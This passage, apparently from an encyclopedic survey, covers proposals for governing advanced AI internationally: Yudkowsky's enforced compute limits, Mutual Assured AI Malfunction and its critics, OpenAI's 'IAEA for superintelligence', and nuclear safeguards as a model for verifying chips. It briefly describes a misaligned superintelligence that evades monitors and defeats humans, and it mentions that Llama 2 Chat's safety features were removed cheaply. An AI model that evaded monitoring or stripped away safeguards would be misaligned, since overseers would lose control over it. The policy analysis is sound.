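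Yudkowsky answered his critics on Twitter on 30 and 31 March, and a later copy of the *Time* essay includes his replies. He told those who accused him of calling for violence that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, and that he had only been frank about the consequences. He distinguished lawful force, such as a police officer's, from unlawful force. For example, he thought restrictive housing laws were wrong but did not endorse shooting the city councillor who enforced them.

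He also denied proposing nuclear strikes. He meant that countries should destroy the data centre with conventional weapons, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The "risk of nuclear exchange" in the essay was the risk that the other side would retaliate.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky returned to the difference between states and individuals. He argued that private violence would be useless as well as wrong, because removing one company, one researcher or even one country's data centre would not change the overall course of AI development. In his view, only a rule that binds everyone would do that.

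The comparison with the police works well for countries that have signed a treaty, but less well for those that have not, which are the countries the air strikes were meant for. Treaties normally bind only their signatories, as Yudkowsky acknowledged, and the UN Charter allows countries to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. He called a strike on a non-signatory "extraordinary" but named a precedent, Israel's bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor in 1981. The Security Council unanimously condemned that raid, and historians still disagree about whether it slowed Iraq's nuclear programme. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

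### War, surveillance and power

Yudkowsky argued that countries should reduce the danger of war by announcing in advance what they would do. He imagined that Britain, the United States and China saw large training runs as a threat to their survival, and that Russia was building a computing cluster. If Russia expected the allies to back down, it might go ahead, and the allies might then bomb the cluster anyway. The result would be a war that a clear warning could have prevented. He thought that unclear warnings of this kind had started both world wars.

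But even a clear threat may look like a bluff, because a nuclear-armed government would know that the allies had strong reasons not to attack it. It might also fear that giving in once would invite further demands. It could respond by hiding its clusters and working faster, and the allies would then have to choose between backing down and going to war.

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, noted that countries never signed a treaty to bomb suspected reactors. States used force against nuclear programmes only occasionally, and nuclear weapons still spread less than many experts had feared. This suggests that states can limit a dangerous technology without a standing threat of air strikes. Yudkowsky could reply that the world can tolerate a few more nuclear powers but not one superhuman AI.

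Governments that feared AI enough to risk a nuclear war over it could first cut off a violator's supply of chips, impose sanctions and spend enormous sums on safety research. Nothing in the essay rules this out, and Yudkowsky asked only that they be willing to use force if it came to that. But taking all these steps would lower the risk of extinction, and therefore the risk of war that governments ought to accept.

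Ordinary owners complain that a register of all sales would record millions of people who use their GPUs for games and will never train a large model. The essay sets no lower limit and no rules on who may see the records. Yudkowsky's later proposal, in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, is much narrower. He wants countries to gather the "hugely expensive specialized chips" in a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. That would spare the owners of gaming computers, but it would cover running large AI models as well as training them, so every company that offers a chatbot would need the supervisors' permission.

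The supervisors would have great power, and so would the countries that enforced their decisions. The LessWrong reader who compared the risks also warned of "GPU imperialism", and he feared that a long moratorium would delay medical advances and cause technological stagnation. Yudkowsky's refusal to exempt governments partly addresses the worry about imperialism, because the enforcing countries could not build the forbidden systems either. But they would still set the limit on computing power and decide whose data centre had exceeded it, and only countries with strong armed forces could carry out the threat.

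Scholars have made a similar criticism of the nuclear order. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She notes that plans relying on a club of technologically advanced states risk deepening global inequality. One of these works concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. China or Russia could easily see an American-led limit on chips the same way.

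Yudkowsky did not expect governments to adopt his proposal. He wrote on 31 March 2023 that he had spent twenty years trying to find other options and that he now expected everyone to die.

### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the case in a book. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) summarises their argument. Engineers "grow" a model through training, and nobody can tell from its parameters what it will do. Training for success also tends to produce systems that act as if they had goals, just as a chess program acts as if it wanted to win. These goals may differ from those the engineers intended, much as evolution favoured people who survived and reproduced, yet people crave ice cream and crisps. A superintelligence with odd goals of its own would have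 little use for humans and would defeat them.

The book proposes an international treaty to monitor most high-performance AI chips and stop any research that could lead to superintelligence. According to *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review in Reason, the proposal would bar anyone from owning more than eight of the most advanced GPUs without oversight, and a coalition of countries would destroy rogue data centres. Like the essay, the book accepts that this could risk nuclear war. A draft treaty accompanied the book.

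The limit of eight protects ordinary owners of gaming computers better than the essay did, but it is still very low. A standard AI server holds eight H100s, and many university departments own more than one. Each H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, so at 35% of peak one server would perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP in 90 days, or a thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4.

Kraus finds the case for extinction vivid but unproven, and he names three questions that the authors leave open:

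- **How hard is it to give an AI the right goals?** The authors compare the task to building space probes and nuclear reactors, where small faults can be fatal. Kraus replies that engineers, unlike evolution, can pause training, test the model and change it. They could also use AI systems to help with safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that an AI clever enough to solve the problem would already be too dangerous to trust.
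- **Would an AI with the wrong goals win?** Intelligence is not the same as power, and the AI would have to get past security measures, other AI systems that monitor it and billions of people.
- **What will happen before anyone builds it?** In the book's central story, a company barely tests its model, there are no meaningful AI laws, and nobody suspects the AI when disaster strikes. Kraus thinks that visible accidents would alarm the public much earlier, and that developers could improve their safety methods with each generation of models. The authors reply that methods which work on weak systems may fail on the first one able to kill everyone. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect such a sharp break.

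Clara Collier is harsher in *More Was Possible*, calling the book "significantly less coherent" than the authors' earlier writings and complaining that they do not fully explain their premises.

These doubts weaken the case for force more than the case for a treaty. Kraus concedes that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. A small chance could justify monitoring chips and testing models carefully, but hardly bombing a nuclear-armed country, because the strike might be more likely than the data centre to cause a catastrophe. Yudkowsky rejects this middle position. He told the New York Times, in remarks quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it everyone dies researchers warn*, that anything short of an effective treaty to shut AI down would be "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

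### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which rejects a voluntary moratorium (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). They argue that armed forces want the same dangerous abilities, such as hacking, that are supposed to trigger a pause. They write that a treaty would be "toothless" without verification and the threat of force. Yudkowsky had also thought that a treaty needed force behind it, but he wanted an alliance to enforce one rule on everybody. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival states to restrain each other out of self-interest, even without a treaty, by threatening to attack each other's data centres.

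Suppose the United States learns that China is close to building a superintelligence. Americans may die along with everyone else if China loses control of it, and if China keeps control, it may quickly develop weapons that overcome even American nuclear forces. The United States has a strong reason to disable the project in either case, and China would have the same reason if the positions were reversed. If both governments understand this, neither should risk racing to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attacks in the Cold War.

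They describe a ladder of responses that a state could climb as its alarm grew:

1. spying on the rival project
2. covert sabotage
3. open cyberattacks
4. physical attacks on data centres or their power plants
5. wider hostilities

They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that the threat is credible because large AI projects are so exposed. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long.

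The paper proposes that states explain in advance what would provoke them and build large data centres far from cities, to keep the stalemate from turning into a war. They would also open the data centres to inspection, so that rivals can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary AI service. Governments would license chip sales in order to "track every AI chip". This resembles Yudkowsky's demand, but it applies only to high-end chips and aims mainly to keep them away from terrorists and rogue states. Large countries could keep training frontier models and competing with each other, whereas Yudkowsky wanted them all to stop.

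### Whether the threat would deter anyone

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy doubt that the nuclear comparison holds and list seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, and the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it. The victim's own weapons would survive, and its counterattack would almost certainly succeed. The weapons do not launch themselves, and both sides know all this. Progress in AI, by contrast, is gradual and partly hidden, so a rival may never have a clear moment to act. A country whose data centre is destroyed can also build another or move its training elsewhere.

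Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this applies the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence depends on retaliation after an attack, while a state following MAIM acts before the rival's project is finished. It therefore does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and the threat can deter even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage. Some of the seven conditions therefore do not apply, but a state that acts early depends even more on detecting the danger in time.

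They propose a red line for that, which they call an "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems develop the next generation without human help. David Abecassis, another critic, objected that this might produce a superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections allow months or years. They add that a red line need not be exact, since American generals have never defined precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response, and rivals still seem reluctant to test the limit.

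Even with a generous timetable, countries would still have to recognise a recursion. Companies hand research over to AI step by step, and from outside, a data centre running automated researchers looks much like one answering customers' questions. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a critique published in AI Frontiers, which Hendrycks edits, mainly argues that countries would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the strategy assumes. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility could lead to rash attacks, but they blame the race for superintelligence itself and propose inspections as a remedy. Countries would then need much of the verification that a treaty requires.

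The threat of sabotage may also be too weak to deter. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, argue that a country which stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If sabotage succeeds nine times out of ten, a country that races still has a 10% chance of winning, while a country that stops has none. The threat deters only if the attacked country stands to lose something more, such as its power plants, its investment or peace with its rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against sabotage would be expensive and slow, and that a government which pressed on regardless would reveal its intentions. These drawbacks make racing less attractive, but they may not stop a government that regards second place as fatal.

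On the other hand, if the attacker threatens too much, its threat may not be believable. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the first Trump administration reserved the right to answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese government considering sabotage would have to weigh possible American domination against possible nuclear war, and it might prefer to risk domination. A LessWrong essay, *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, argues that MAIM therefore does not settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can gain by changing course alone, and that the uncertainty is likely to encourage miscalculation.

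Rehman and colleagues also call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja consider it self-defence because they see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, one that could count as an act of war. Most governments do not see a large training run that way today. Hendrycks and Khoja expect them to change their minds as the danger becomes clearer, but until then, the country that attacks first will look like the aggressor.

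Two of the RAND critics have since suggested ways to make such attacks less tempting. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making the AI industry more resilient. Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, had wanted rivals to agree not to fortify their data centres, because the threat of sabotage restrains only those who remain vulnerable to it.

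## OpenAI's proposal for an IAEA for superintelligence, and whether the nuclear model fits

On 22 May 2023, two months after the pause letter, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international inspectorate for the most advanced AI projects. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence, by which they meant AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at the full range of mental tasks. The three leaders thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations.

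### What OpenAI proposed

The agency would have authority over any project above a threshold of capability or of "resources like compute". It could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards, limit how widely companies deployed them and set the level of security around them. Altman and his colleagues gave no figure for the threshold. They thought tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", which gave them some hope that the idea was workable. Electricity is a natural second measure because large clusters use a great deal of it.

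They suggested that companies could start by voluntarily adopting parts of what the agency might one day require, and that individual countries could then introduce the rules.

Inspection was one of three ideas in the post. Altman and his colleagues also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Developers could either join a project set up by major governments or agree, with the new agency's backing, to limit how fast AI capability grew each year. The third idea was more research into making superintelligence safe, which they described as an open question. The yearly limit has the same weakness as the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4", because there is no agreed scale for measuring that growth.

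Much of the post concerns what the agency should not regulate. Companies and open-source projects could still develop models below the threshold without licences or audits. Altman and his colleagues compared the risks of existing AI systems to those of other internet technologies and thought society's usual ways of managing such risks were adequate. The agency would deal with existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival, while individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say. The proposal did not cover GPT-4, which the signatories of the pause letter had treated as the limit of what was safe to build, or OpenAI's other products at the time.

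They rejected a ban. They argued that because the benefits of superintelligence were so great and the cost of building it was steadily falling, stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail.

An inspectorate would need some of the same surveillance as a ban, because somebody has to find the projects above the threshold that do not come forward. Finding them is easier than enforcing a ban, because a company that may continue its work under supervision has less reason to hide it, and a high threshold leaves fewer sites to watch. But the falling costs that Altman and his colleagues cited against a ban would also, in time, make superintelligence affordable for projects too small for inspectors to notice.

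### Similar calls from 2023 to 2026

Altman had asked for a domestic version six days earlier. According to Quartz, he told Congress that a new agency should license the development of large-scale models, and recommended safety standards and audits. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified at the same hearing, and the AI researcher Anka Reuel had called for a global, neutral, non-profit AI agency in The Economist that April. Altman repeated the IAEA comparison in Abu Dhabi on 6 June, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI* (2023). Guterres endorsed the idea the following week.

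Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has supported two models from nuclear history. When an interviewer asked whether he worried about ending up like Robert Oppenheimer, who led the work on the atomic bomb, Hassabis recommended an international institution such as the IAEA, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). Wasil (2024), in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*, quotes him as favouring a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory, for the last few years of work on AGI. In the version Wasil discusses, governments would prohibit AGI research outside the shared laboratory, so they would still need inspectors to detect anyone who continued it elsewhere.

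Altman was still making the comparison in 2026. At a summit in New Delhi in February, he said the world "may need something like an IAEA" that could respond rapidly to change, and that early versions of true superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported. In July he proposed "a US-led international forum" in the Financial Times. SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the forum as a body of government representatives and technical experts that would set standards, assess risks and restrain the commercial pressure on AI companies to race. Altman named the IAEA as one of three models for it, along with aviation safety rules and international financial standards.

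The July proposal also offers access to the technology to countries that follow the rules, which the 2023 post did not. The IAEA began with a similar bargain. President Eisenhower proposed the agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech both to spread civil nuclear technology and to keep it from being used for weapons. American leadership may make rivals less willing to accept the bargain, since they could see it as a bid for dominance, as the Soviet Union saw the American plan of 1946.

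### How IAEA safeguards work

Nuclear power stations and nuclear bombs use related materials. Natural uranium contains little of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so fuel plants enrich it, usually by spinning it as a gas in centrifuges. The same centrifuges, rearranged, can enrich it further, enough for a bomb. Reactors also produce plutonium, the other bomb material. Designing and assembling a simple bomb is easier than obtaining the material, so the IAEA concentrates on tracking uranium and plutonium.

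The IAEA's authority comes mainly from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. The treaty recognises five countries as nuclear-weapon states. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all their nuclear material.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains the system in detail. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team and published it in April 2023, a month before the company's post. At the sites a country has declared, safeguards work like this:

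1. The country reports which facilities hold nuclear material and how they are laid out. Mines and mills are exempt.
2. The operators record how much material arrives, leaves and stays, and the country passes these accounts to the IAEA.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They count and weigh containers, use radiation detectors and send samples to laboratories. They come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, and also make some visits at random.
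4. Between visits, tamper-proof seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored material. If nobody has, the last count still holds. Inspectors call this "continuity of knowledge".
5. If something does not add up, the agency asks for an explanation, repeats its measurements or requests a special inspection.
6. If serious doubts remain, it reports the country to the UN Security Council. It does not have to prove that the country is making a bomb, only that it cannot confirm the opposite.

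Inspectors do not have to measure everything precisely, because random sampling gives them a good chance of finding a discrepancy:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share of containers tampered with)^(number checked)

If a country has removed material from 1% of the containers at a site, inspectors who check 230 at random have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the affected containers, even if the site holds tens of thousands. If it has tampered with 10%, they need to check only 22. The IAEA aims for a 90–95% chance of detecting the loss of a "significant quantity" of the most sensitive material. This is the amount it estimates one bomb requires, either 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics think a bomb could require only an eighth to a half as much.

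These measures do not find secret plants. The officials who designed the system around 1970 reportedly assumed that intelligence agencies would detect such plants, and that countries would not let inspectors move freely around their territory. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors learned that Iraq had come close to building a bomb, partly through work in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. According to the IAEA, they can enter any building on a nuclear site, sometimes at two hours' notice, and take environmental samples at undeclared locations. A cloth wiped across a surface can pick up particles of uranium that the country has not accounted for.

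Even so, inspectors rarely find suspect sites on their own. Baker counts four countries where the IAEA investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear sites. Its investigations in Syria, North Korea and Iran began mainly because of tips from intelligence agencies, and in Iraq it had special powers after the country's defeat.

The IAEA carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 sites in 190 countries in 2024. It could conclude that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of the 137 countries that had both a full safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. It was still checking another 61 for undeclared activity. The overall record is nevertheless good. Baker finds that no country has acquired nuclear weapons while a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (North Korea announced its withdrawal first), and that none has diverted a significant quantity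 of material from a site under full safeguards.

### From uranium to AI chips

Sastry and colleagues compare compute to uranium in an appendix to their 2024 overview. Mining companies turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake, and enrichment plants turn that into fuel or bomb material. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train models that may or may not reach a dangerous level of capability. Every stage is slow, difficult and expensive, and outsiders can potentially monitor it.

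Sastry and colleagues point out that the parallel is inexact. Centrifuges process uranium during enrichment and chips process data during training, so a chip corresponds to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant.

AI inspectors would have to track computing hardware, whereas ordinary nuclear safeguards concentrate on nuclear material. The closest precedent is the 2015 agreement with Iran, under which the IAEA continuously monitored the places where Iran made centrifuges and stored spare ones. Iran also needed approval for a wide range of nuclear-related purchases abroad. These measures went well beyond normal safeguards, and no country except Iran ever accepted them.

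Baker works out how a similar system could account for AI chips. The table lists the main steps of nuclear safeguards, their counterparts for chips, and where each comparison fails.

| Nuclear safeguards | Counterpart for AI chips | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Countries declare their nuclear sites | Countries declare chip factories, storage sites and data centres | Companies owned many chips before anyone kept accounts |
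| Operators account for uranium and plutonium by weight | Owners report each chip by a unique identifier | The number of chips that matters falls as algorithms improve |
| Inspectors measure a random sample of containers | Inspectors ask to see a random sample of chips | Seeing a chip does not reveal what it has computed |
| Seals and cameras protect stored material between visits | Cameras watch storage sites and data centres | Chips in use keep working between visits |
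| Inspectors return every one to twelve months | Inspectors make regular and surprise visits | A developer can finish a training run and copy the model in between |
| Swabs reveal uranium particles | Satellite images, purchase records and tips reveal hidden data centres | Chips leave no comparable residue |

The falling amount of compute needed for a given AI capability is the hardest of these problems to solve with better inspection. Experts argue about how much plutonium a bomb needs, but that amount does not fall from year to year. Inspectors who defined a significant quantity of chips would have to keep lowering it, and would eventually be searching for a few racks of equipment.

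Inspectors would also have less time to catch a violation at a data center than at a nuclear site. The IAEA times its inspections to catch a diversion of nuclear material before the country can finish a bomb. Lee calculates that the Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete a training run of GPT-4's size about every 31 hours. Monthly visits would be useless against a run that short unless the chips kept a reliable record of their past work, as Shavit proposes.

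Once a training run is over, the finished model can spread in a way that enriched uranium cannot. Sastry and colleagues note that people who obtained information about bomb designs often could not build a bomb because they lacked the material and skills. But if a company releases a model's parameters, or a thief steals them, someone with moderate expertise can use the model without repeating the training, and a chip inspectorate could not prevent it. Researchers needed only $200 and a single GPU to remove the safety features from Llama 2 Chat, whose parameters Meta had published.

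Chips are easier to control in one respect. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each sensitive product that nuclear exporters restrict, while some steps in making AI chips depend on a single company.

### Would states agree on the threat?

Ian Stewart, a specialist in nuclear non-proliferation, objected within three weeks of OpenAI's post. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (Stewart, 2023), he argued that states act together only after they agree on what a threat is and that it is credible. Everyone had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima, but he wrote that nobody had yet established a credible path by which AI could destroy the world. Researchers were looking for one, and he thought they should continue.

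Governments have since moved some way towards agreement, acknowledging at Bletchley Park in November 2023 that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic" harm. But acknowledging that possibility is much easier than opening their data centres to foreign inspectors. Baker himself expected countries to accept less intrusive checks for AI than for nuclear weapons as long as they gave AI security a low priority.

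Baker suggests starting with a limited system that can be strengthened later. The first IAEA safeguards covered little more than research reactors. Over the 1960s the agency extended them to every declared nuclear facility in a country, and it began to search seriously for undeclared ones only after Iraq. In the agency's early years, governments would have considered surprise inspections an unacceptable violation of sovereignty. A modest scheme for AI could likewise create habits and legal powers before anyone needed them.

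This is sound advice, but the same history partly supports Stewart. Crises drove the major improvements. Baker says the Cuban Missile Crisis persuaded world leaders to do more about nuclear arms, and Iraq led to the Additional Protocol. Progress was also slow. The IAEA was founded twelve years after Hiroshima, and the treaty that gave it most of its work came eleven years after that. Altman and his colleagues thought AI might surpass human experts within ten years. If Yudkowsky is right that the first disaster would be the last, governments would never have the chance to learn from a failure like Iraq.

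### Can inspectors measure anything useful?

In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, written for Chatham House, a British research institute, Afina and Lewis (2023) argued on technical grounds that verification like the IAEA's would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials, which give off unique signatures that inspectors can detect even in tiny traces. AI, in their view, is mostly software with countless ordinary uses. Training may take a supercomputer, but people can copy the result, and open-source models make containment even harder.

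They called the agency "extraordinarily successful" apart from Iraq. They saw no hard scientific evidence that AI posed an existential risk, and worried that talk of one distracted people from existing harms, such as those to ethnic minorities. They preferred an international scientific panel like the one on climate change.

Baker had already proposed avoiding the problem of software by verifying the chips. An inspector can count them, check their identifiers and look for signs of tampering without understanding the model. He argued that, with suitable preparation, checking large training runs would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have managed. He estimated that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear safeguards or less, if inspectors could ignore ordinary consumer chips. The IAEA spent roughly $150 million on verification in 2022, less than a fifth of what the hardware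 for GPT-4 cost.

The history of undeclared nuclear sites also makes it somewhat less important that AI chips leave no physical traces, because environmental samples mostly confirm a suspicion that someone else has raised. A satellite image or an informant can point to a hidden data centre as well as to a hidden enrichment plant, and inspectors who get inside will recognise thousands of AI chips. Traces matter more when the owner has time to clear the building. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three suspected sites in Iran and could demand an explanation, but they would have nothing to analyse in an empty hall that once held AI chips. Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material at ports and borders because, as Sastry and colleagues note, they are not radioactive.

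*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) applies the objection to the models themselves, pointing out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. No comparable method can show in advance that an AI system will cause harm. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks hope to find one, but their results would not yet convince all experts.

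Baker's proposal does not solve this problem, which affects OpenAI's plan more than it would affect a simple limit on compute. Safeguards inspectors check where nuclear material is and how much there is. OpenAI's agency would also have to "test for compliance with safety standards", which would require knowing how to recognize a dangerous model.

Baker's optimism depends on governments setting up an initial, incomplete inspection system and on researchers developing affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets. He concedes that nuclear history has no obvious equivalent to checks on software or computer hardware. His case is therefore stronger for counting chips than for finding out what they were used for.

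### Private companies and the leading powers

Hatz lists among the most common criticisms of the nuclear comparison that governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, while private companies lead in AI. This difference is less serious than it sounds, because private companies also own many nuclear power stations. Under safeguards, each government requires the operators on its territory to keep accounts of their nuclear material and admit inspectors. An AI treaty could work the same way, and OpenAI's plan to have individual countries introduce the rules before an agency took over would help prepare for it.

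Companies would still worry about trade secrets. Nuclear firms did too, but countries accepted cameras and inspectors near secret centrifuge designs, with many precautions. Some countries also feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, and the nuclear-weapon states eased that concern by volunteering their own commercial plants for safeguards. AI developers have more at stake because a spy who copies a model's parameters has the whole product, whereas an inspector who glimpses a centrifuge would still have to build one.

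A bigger mismatch is that the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires IAEA safeguards inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. In AI, the countries that most need watching are the leaders, the United States and China, and the treaty allows both to keep their nuclear weapons.

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent. The two governments limited their missiles in the INF Treaty of 1987 and the later START agreements and verified the limits themselves, without the IAEA. They told each other where their nuclear bases were and allowed 10 to 28 inspections a year. To protect secrets, the hosts put soft covers over the front of an opened missile, so inspectors could count the warheads but not study them. Baker finds only one allegation of serious secret cheating under these treaties. Twenty-six years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia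 of testing a forbidden missile.

Such trust took a long time to develop. In the negotiations that led to the first arms limits in 1972, the Soviet Union refused inspections because it feared espionage, so both sides relied on satellites and other remote surveillance. Satellite images can be used to count missile silos but not to tell what a data centre is calculating, so an American and Chinese agreement on AI would need inspectors, or an equally good way to verify compliance, from the beginning.

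### Enforcement in Iran, Syria and Russia

The IAEA can detect violations but cannot stop them. Wasil examines three cases, one involving the IAEA and two involving its counterpart, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

Iran began a secret nuclear programme around the turn of the century. After whistleblowers exposed it, the IAEA inspected the sites, found Iran in breach of the treaty and reported it to the Security Council. Sanctions and then negotiations followed. In 2015 Iran agreed to restrict its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The agreement took effect in 2016. Two years later, President Trump badly weakened it by withdrawing the United States and restoring American sanctions.

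The Iranian case has become much worse since Wasil wrote. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. In January 2026, the IAEA warned Iran that without reports and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted declared material. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally untenable. In February, the agency stopped all its work on the ground because of the military conflict. Its director general reported that by June inspectors had returned to one power station but had not seen the bombed sites for almost a year, and had lost continuity of knowledge about the material there. In 2023, Afina and Lewis had counted Iran among the agency's successes, though they added "thus far".

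Yudkowsky's plan and that of Hendrycks and colleagues would both have backed monitoring with the threat of attacks on data centres, but in Iran, attacks left inspectors knowing less. Chips that survived an air strike would be easier to move and hide than a damaged enrichment plant, and their owner would have a strong reason to keep inspectors away.

The chemical weapons cases show how a powerful country can block enforcement. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for violating the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Russia supported Syria, and the Security Council took no stronger action. In 2024, the United States determined that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the OPCW's governing council, but the OPCW did not officially investigate the allegations.

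The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can each veto Security Council resolutions, so an AI agency that depended on the Council could expose a violation by either country but not punish it. Wasil still considers inspections worthwhile because a trusted body can establish facts that other governments will believe, as the IAEA did in Iran during the 2000s. He also thinks an AI agreement only has to last until researchers learn how to control advanced AI, which might take 10, 30 or 50 years. The United States, however, left the nuclear agreement with Iran after only two years.

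### The case against a nuclear framework

The security scholars Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the nuclear comparison altogether in their 2025 article for AI Frontiers. They give three reasons, some of which do not apply to what OpenAI actually proposed.

Their first argument is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Nuclear technology has one overwhelmingly important use in world politics, the bomb, and supplies less than 10% of the world's energy. AI is useful in almost every industry, and most of its military uses will not be weapons, so rules designed for bombs would burden a lot of harmless activity. This is a good argument against nuclear-style controls on AI in general, but a weaker one against the agency OpenAI wanted, which would ignore everything below a high threshold.

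They also argue that AI has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but smugglers have taken large numbers of advanced Nvidia chips to China despite American controls. Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to match the leading manufacturers in time, and better algorithms may make the best chips less important. North Korea also evaded nuclear controls, and Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that it built up its programme partly through illegal supply networks. But smuggled chips need only electricity and data, whereas smuggled centrifuge parts are useless without uranium, which is itself under safeguards.

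Finally, Horowitz and Kahn argue that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and that even one old bomb changes how others treat it, whereas the advantage from AI grows gradually with performance. A country with a slightly weaker model loses little, so denying it the best one achieves less than denying it a bomb. They admit that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a permanent lead, but they consider the idea ambiguous and unproven. Their disagreement with OpenAI therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence is a realistic prospect. If it is not, OpenAI's proposed agency would have nothing to do, because its remit covers only superintelligence.

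The two sides partly agree on what chip controls can achieve. Horowitz and Kahn say that export controls provide time before competitors catch up, and that the main question is how to use it. Sastry and colleagues also suggest that controls on compute may influence when people get a capability more than whether they get it, and they want society to use the delay to prepare. Horowitz and Kahn would put the effort into standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications, because they think an "IAEA for AI" would distract governments from more practical work.

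### How researchers use the comparison

In a 2025 review, Hatz asks how the comparison is useful if the two technologies differ so much. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language works that used nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, and followed up their references. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations. The remaining 43 fell into four groups: the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety rules.

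The works on institutions often discuss the IAEA, but most stress the model's limits, and many consider it a mistake to copy any single organisation. Hatz still finds the comparison valuable, because much of the research does not depend on a close resemblance. Some researchers borrow concepts, as Hendrycks and colleagues did when they adapted mutual assured destruction. Others look for mistakes to avoid. For example, the physicists who tried to keep atomic research secret had limited success, and Soviet spies penetrated the American bomb project. One study concludes that developers should not rely on secrecy to preserve their lead and postpone safety research until just before they build a powerful AI.

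Nuclear history also makes ambitious ideas for AI easier to discuss. Between 1944 and 1951, scientists and officials seriously considered giving an international body control of fissile material and a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The proposals failed, but people proposing something similar for AI can point out that governments once debated the idea.

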